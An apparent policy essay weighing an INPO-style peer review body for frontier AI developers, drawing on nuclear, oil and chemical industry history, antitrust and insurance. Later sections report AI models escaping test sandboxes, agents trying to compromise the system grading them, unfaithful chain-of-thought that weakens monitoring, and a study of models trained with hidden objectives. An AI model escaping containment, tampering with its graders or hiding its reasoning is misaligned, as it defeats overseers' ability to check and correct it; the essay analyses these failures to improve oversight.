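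He adds a danger that doesn't require anyone to be careless. If several well-meaning developers each decide alone whether a powerful system is safe to release, one who wrongly judges it safe could cause a disaster. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of five developers independently has a 5 percent chance of misjudging a dangerous system as safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Peer review could reduce this risk by requiring that developer to explain its reasoning to the other four before release.

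Some AI executives already talk the way the utilities did in 1979. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a conference in September 2026 that people get very scared at any suggestion that part of the industry might not do the right thing, CNA reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed that the companies need to coordinate, arguing that each developer already has strong incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

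The bigger difficulty is that an AI developer may gain from a rival's accident. Duke Power could not take over Three Mile Island's customers after the meltdown, but a business that stops trusting one company's model can often switch to another's within days. Trout also points out that the government may rescue an industry it considers vital to national security. Developers who expect to be rescued have less reason to police one another.

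Even a real shared cost may not make companies act. In 1975 Congress made every nuclear operator liable to contribute if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeded that plant's insurance. Trout notes that the operators still did not set up an effective body to police themselves until after a disaster.

The offshore oil industry also had a disaster, the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, after which the government suspended deepwater drilling for every company in the Gulf of Mexico. Michael Morris of American Electric Power told Claims Journal that with a body like INPO, drillers would have shared lessons about well pressure long before the accident. In January 2011, the presidential commission on the spill recommended creating such a body and keeping it separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry. But the institute founded the Center for Offshore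 Safety within its own organisation that year.

The centre took INPO as a model but left out much of what makes INPO uncomfortable for its members. The centre focuses mainly on companies' safety management systems, the procedures for identifying and controlling hazards, which federal rules made compulsory after the spill. It writes guidance, accredits the outside firms that audit these systems and publishes pooled figures on incidents. It has no equivalent of INPO's annual meeting of chief executives. Its results are hard to judge because nobody appears to have separated its effect on accidents from that of the new federal rules. The oil companies chose this much milder arrangement even though an accident at one company could harm them all and they had INPO to copy.

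### Few firms, and whether all would join

In the Los Angeles Times, David Victor sees the AI industry's concentration as an advantage and warns that delay may allow more firms to enter, bringing new kinds of risk. Judging only by the number of companies, AI looks easier to organise than nuclear power did, since INPO had to recruit 64.

The leading developers have not all joined the same initiatives. Six companies signed the White House accord in September. Three of them, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were also planning a joint standards body, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). In November ten AI companies signed a declaration in Paris, promising to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta were not among them, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration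 on AI safety and security*. Only Anthropic and OpenAI are involved in all three.

Even if every AI developer joined a peer review body, its oversight would not cover everyone who runs open models. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, people outside any agreement can modify and run it. Nuclear operators did not face a similar risk of outsiders copying their reactors.

The chemical industry also shows that getting companies to join a safety programme is easier than enforcing its rules. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt safety and environmental codes. In its first decade the programme relied largely on companies' reports of their own progress, with no outside inspection and no serious penalty for ignoring the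 codes.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme from 1987 to 1996. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. A programme that improves every member's reputation without checking their conduct is most attractive to companies with bad reputations. However, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that membership reduced accidents, perhaps because companies kept the promises that also protected their own plants.

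So far the AI agreements look more like early Responsible Care than like INPO, though the White House accord now has some deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards are in place.

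### Rivalry, trade secrets and the cartel charge

An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks learning how Anthropic trains its models would leave with information worth a great deal of money. The utilities didn't have this problem because they were regional monopolies.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think developers can manage the secrecy problem. Companies already open their files to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers under strict terms. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see it, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it. This is convincing for professional auditors but much less so for rivals' employees, who would go back to building competing products. The reviewers who get the deepest access to AI developers will therefore probably not be peers.

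Cooperation between competitors also raises questions under antitrust law, which forbids companies to agree to limit competition. One company can test another's model for dangerous behaviour without either agreeing when to release anything, but much of the argument in autumn 2026 did not distinguish such reviews from agreements to slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for a waiver that would let rival developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see such limits as a deal between competitors to restrict output, and that existing legal protections cover them only partly.

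Antitrust officials seem to accept this distinction. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head invited developers to discuss specific worries. In 2014 the government told companies that they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, as long as they did not share prices, output or business plans. A similar statement about AI faults would probably cover most of what a peer reviewer needs to exchange.

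OpenAI's policy chief said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. A Republican and a Democratic senator nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats and loss of control over AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Some extra legal certainty would help. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* noted that the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. An opinion article, OpEdNews' *Big AI*, mentions a suit that four subscribers filed in September, accusing four developers of colluding to slow AI down.

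Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, objects to the leading developers' plans for reasons beyond antitrust law. When he accused the big American developers of forming a cartel, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who writes them and whose interests they protect. He argues in Karadeglia and Lord (2026), *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, that the solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was similarly suspicious, saying that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging".

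Gomez's objection is a good one, even though he competes with the companies he is criticising. A developer that helps decide when a model is safe enough to release can also influence when a rival's model reaches the market. INPO's early history is no reassurance about this risk, because its founders had no new entrants to keep out. Cohere did sign the Paris declaration, so Gomez evidently accepts some common commitments if a wider group helps to write them.

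A standards body could answer much of this by leaving release dates alone, publishing its criteria and giving smaller developers a vote. It could also exempt them from the costs. *Big AI* gives the hypothetical example of an inventor with a new model on a server in his garage, crushed by rules that only giant companies can afford to follow. The rules that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, would not apply to him. They cover only developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have begun or completed a training run of at least 10²⁶ calculations, a level that only the largest runs reach.

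### Reviewers and measures

INPO could borrow hundreds of people a year who already knew how to run a reactor, but expertise in frontier AI is concentrated in a few companies that compete fiercely for it. ARI concludes that no healthy market of independent AI verifiers exists, and proposes that the government do all the examining at first. Victor is more hopeful about finding staff for his consortium. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to an insurer they owned jointly.

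Efforts to make reviewers independent will reduce the number available. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for anyone who moves between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction. That would stop an engineer from going easy on a company he hopes to join, but it would keep some of the best-qualified people out of reviewing during the wait. INPO took the opposite approach and treated a reviewer's job at another plant as his main qualification.

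Reviewers also need to know what good performance looks like. Nuclear operators agreed that fewer scrams and lower radiation doses were better. AI developers have many tests, but models can do well on a familiar test because they have in effect learned the answers. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the federal government's AI testing centre, is meant to avoid this by keeping its questions private. The best models answered about 67 percent correctly. Because the questions concern knowledge that could serve good or bad purposes, it isn't obvious whether a higher score would be better.

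Incident counts are harder to compare across AI developers than scram counts are across reactors. A reactor scrams whether or not anyone is looking for trouble, but a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. Fladgate cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which AI agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. If a review body ranked companies by the number of such cases, it would reward those that monitored their agents least.

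The lack of agreed numbers is a serious weakness but probably not a fatal one. Much of an INPO evaluation also rests on judgement, and an experienced reviewer does not need a benchmark to see that a company ignores warnings. The AI industry, however, lacks a record against which to check such judgements later.

### A regulator or an insurer behind the reviewer

INPO had the backing of the NRC and of the industry's mutual insurer, NEIL. According to Trout, a utility can't buy insurance from NEIL unless it belongs to INPO. An AI developer that ignored a bad review in 2026 would face no consequence as definite.

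Victor thinks the American government has lost the ability to intervene credibly, whoever is president. ARI describes the opposite problem, saying that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished a framework for testing advanced models, but the framework is voluntary. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) found that the White House had not disclosed the document or the measures it would use. If ARI is right, the government has some power over developers, but they cannot tell what will lead the government to use it. This gives a developer's executives good reason to stay on friendly terms with the White House and less reason to fix the particular weakness a reviewer has found.

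State laws provide some of the missing pressure. ARI says three states have enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will handle serious risks. California's 2025 law also makes large developers disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to use any. ARI complains that the state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate.

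Courts might hold developers to standards beyond those in their own frameworks. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner negligent because the boat had no working radio, even though tugboats commonly had none. A court could likewise find a developer negligent for ignoring a voluntary safety standard, even if its rivals ignored it too. This would give reviewers' recommendations some legal force without a new law, though only after someone had been harmed and had sued.

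ARI wants the federal government to set minimum standards and check compliance itself. Federal examiners would assess separately whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers could later help with the first assessment, but the government would always make the second. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs, and no verifier could depend too heavily on one customer. In an emergency, officials could halt a system for 72 hours and would then need to ask a court for more time.

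This comes close to what Senator Bernie Sanders demanded in September, when he called for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. Sanders is right if the industry offers peer review as a replacement for law. INPO never replaced law, and William Reilly, who co-chaired the Deepwater Horizon commission, said that an INPO for oil would have to supplement strong federal regulation. The AI industry may create its body before such regulation exists. Altman reportedly told his staff that a standards body would have to be created without relying on the US government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Starting without the government is reasonable while Congress is stuck, provided the companies do not use the new body as an argument against legislation.

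Trout would have an insurer do much of the enforcing. He proposes that the law require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. They could not use their own insurance subsidiaries to meet the requirement, as the largest would otherwise do. From conversations with insurers, he expects ordinary insurers to offer perhaps a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million a year for $300 million of cover. He doubts that anyone would sell much more than $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual insurer like NEIL, or the government could force insurance companies to create a joint one.

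A mutual would give each developer a direct financial stake in the others' safety, which competition otherwise weakens. One objection is that nobody knows how to price the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Trout replies that an insurer can still insist on particular precautions, and that a government agency would find the risk just as hard to assess. Insurance does not guarantee safety, since Three Mile Island's owner already had liability cover from an insurer that its customers did not own. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better, but one accident is weak evidence. His plan also depends on Congress passing a law, so it cannot make up for a government that does nothing.

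If neither a regulator nor an insurer is ready to act, publicity matters more, but companies that would all suffer from one company's failure have an interest in keeping quiet. Trout recounts that when Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. INPO's secrecy was tolerable because the NRC published its own inspection findings. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a public summary or redacted report, with the full version going to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. That seems the least the public should accept while there is no AI equivalent of the NRC's reports.

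### Keeping up with new models

A reactor changes little in the year after an INPO visit, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it. An INPO-style report on a particular model could therefore be out of date by the time it reaches the chief executive.

They suggest reviewing different things on different schedules. Management and safety culture change slowly enough that an occasional thorough visit would be sufficient. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated checks would monitor the parts that change daily. INPO's own methods have moved in this direction. ARI would also require a quarterly report on how far a developer has automated its own research, and another within four business days of any major change.

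This could work well for products that the public already uses, but it would be harder for models that a company uses only internally. Kierans and colleagues point out that developers may keep their most advanced systems in-house for long periods, using them to build the next generation with less and less human supervision. Only someone with continuing access to the company has much chance of keeping track of those models.

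### The premises that AI reviewers share

The engineers, the plant's owners and the NRC all trusted the same mistaken argument about leaking nozzles, so more access and faster reviews would not have prevented the damage at Davis-Besse. AI developers and their evaluators also share assumptions. One is that sandboxes, the computing environments where developers test models for dangerous skills, are sealed off from the outside world. By the end of September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that models had escaped from theirs, according to Fladgate. An engineer from any of the four who reviewed another's sandbox a year earlier might well have approved it because it resembled their own company's.

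A second premise is that people can learn what a model is doing or planning by reading its reasoning. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. Developers and outside evaluators, often with another model's help, search this text for signs that the model plans to cheat or do harm. METR used the agents' written reasoning when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that this method had become less reliable.

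Researchers had anticipated the problem. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring models' written reasoning but called the method fragile, and said developers should track whether it still worked. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models test questions with hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The nuclear industry was much less suspicious of its 1993 argument about nozzles.

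People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, the British government's AI institute and other organisations wrote the 2025 recommendation. These organisations would also supply most of the reviewers. If four reviewers read the same model's reasoning and find nothing wrong, their agreement still rests on a single piece of evidence.

The people designing AI oversight also know one another. Brundage and colleagues' paper lists Trout and three METR employees as contributors, and Trout thanks the ARI blueprint's main author for comments on his own proposal. Contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim in a paper, and a young field is bound to be small. Still, it would be a mistake to treat the three proposals' agreement on the need for outside checks as three independent judgments. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges funding and personal links between METR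 and Anthropic's leadership. It offers no evidence that these links affected any finding, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

ARI has a promising idea for catching mistakes. Two separate examiners would eventually look at each type of risk, and a marked difference between their conclusions would lead to further scrutiny. At Davis-Besse, however, the NRC and INPO largely agreed. If two examiners both trust a model's written reasoning, they will both miss whatever it leaves out, and their agreement won't trigger further scrutiny.

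The remedy is to make the examiners use different evidence. One could read the model's reasoning while the other worked only from records of its actions, such as which files it changed and which computers it contacted. The second would need records that the model could not alter, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident also tried to compromise the system grading them.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit list its assumptions and lapse when one of them fails, which would also help. Suppose an auditor had cleared ten models, six of them partly based on their written reasoning. Those six findings would have come up for review the day OpenAI published its warning, without anyone having to remember which they were. The NRC had no such list when the cracks at Oconee disproved part of the 1993 argument.

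The most direct way to find out what reviewers miss is to plant a flaw and see whether they find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams had access to the model's inner workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model from outside, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they tested each other's models, and it failed. Repeating the test with many planted flaws would show how often each reviewer misses one and whether they all miss the same ones. INPO has never been able to test its reviewers this way, because nobody would deliberately corrode a working reactor.
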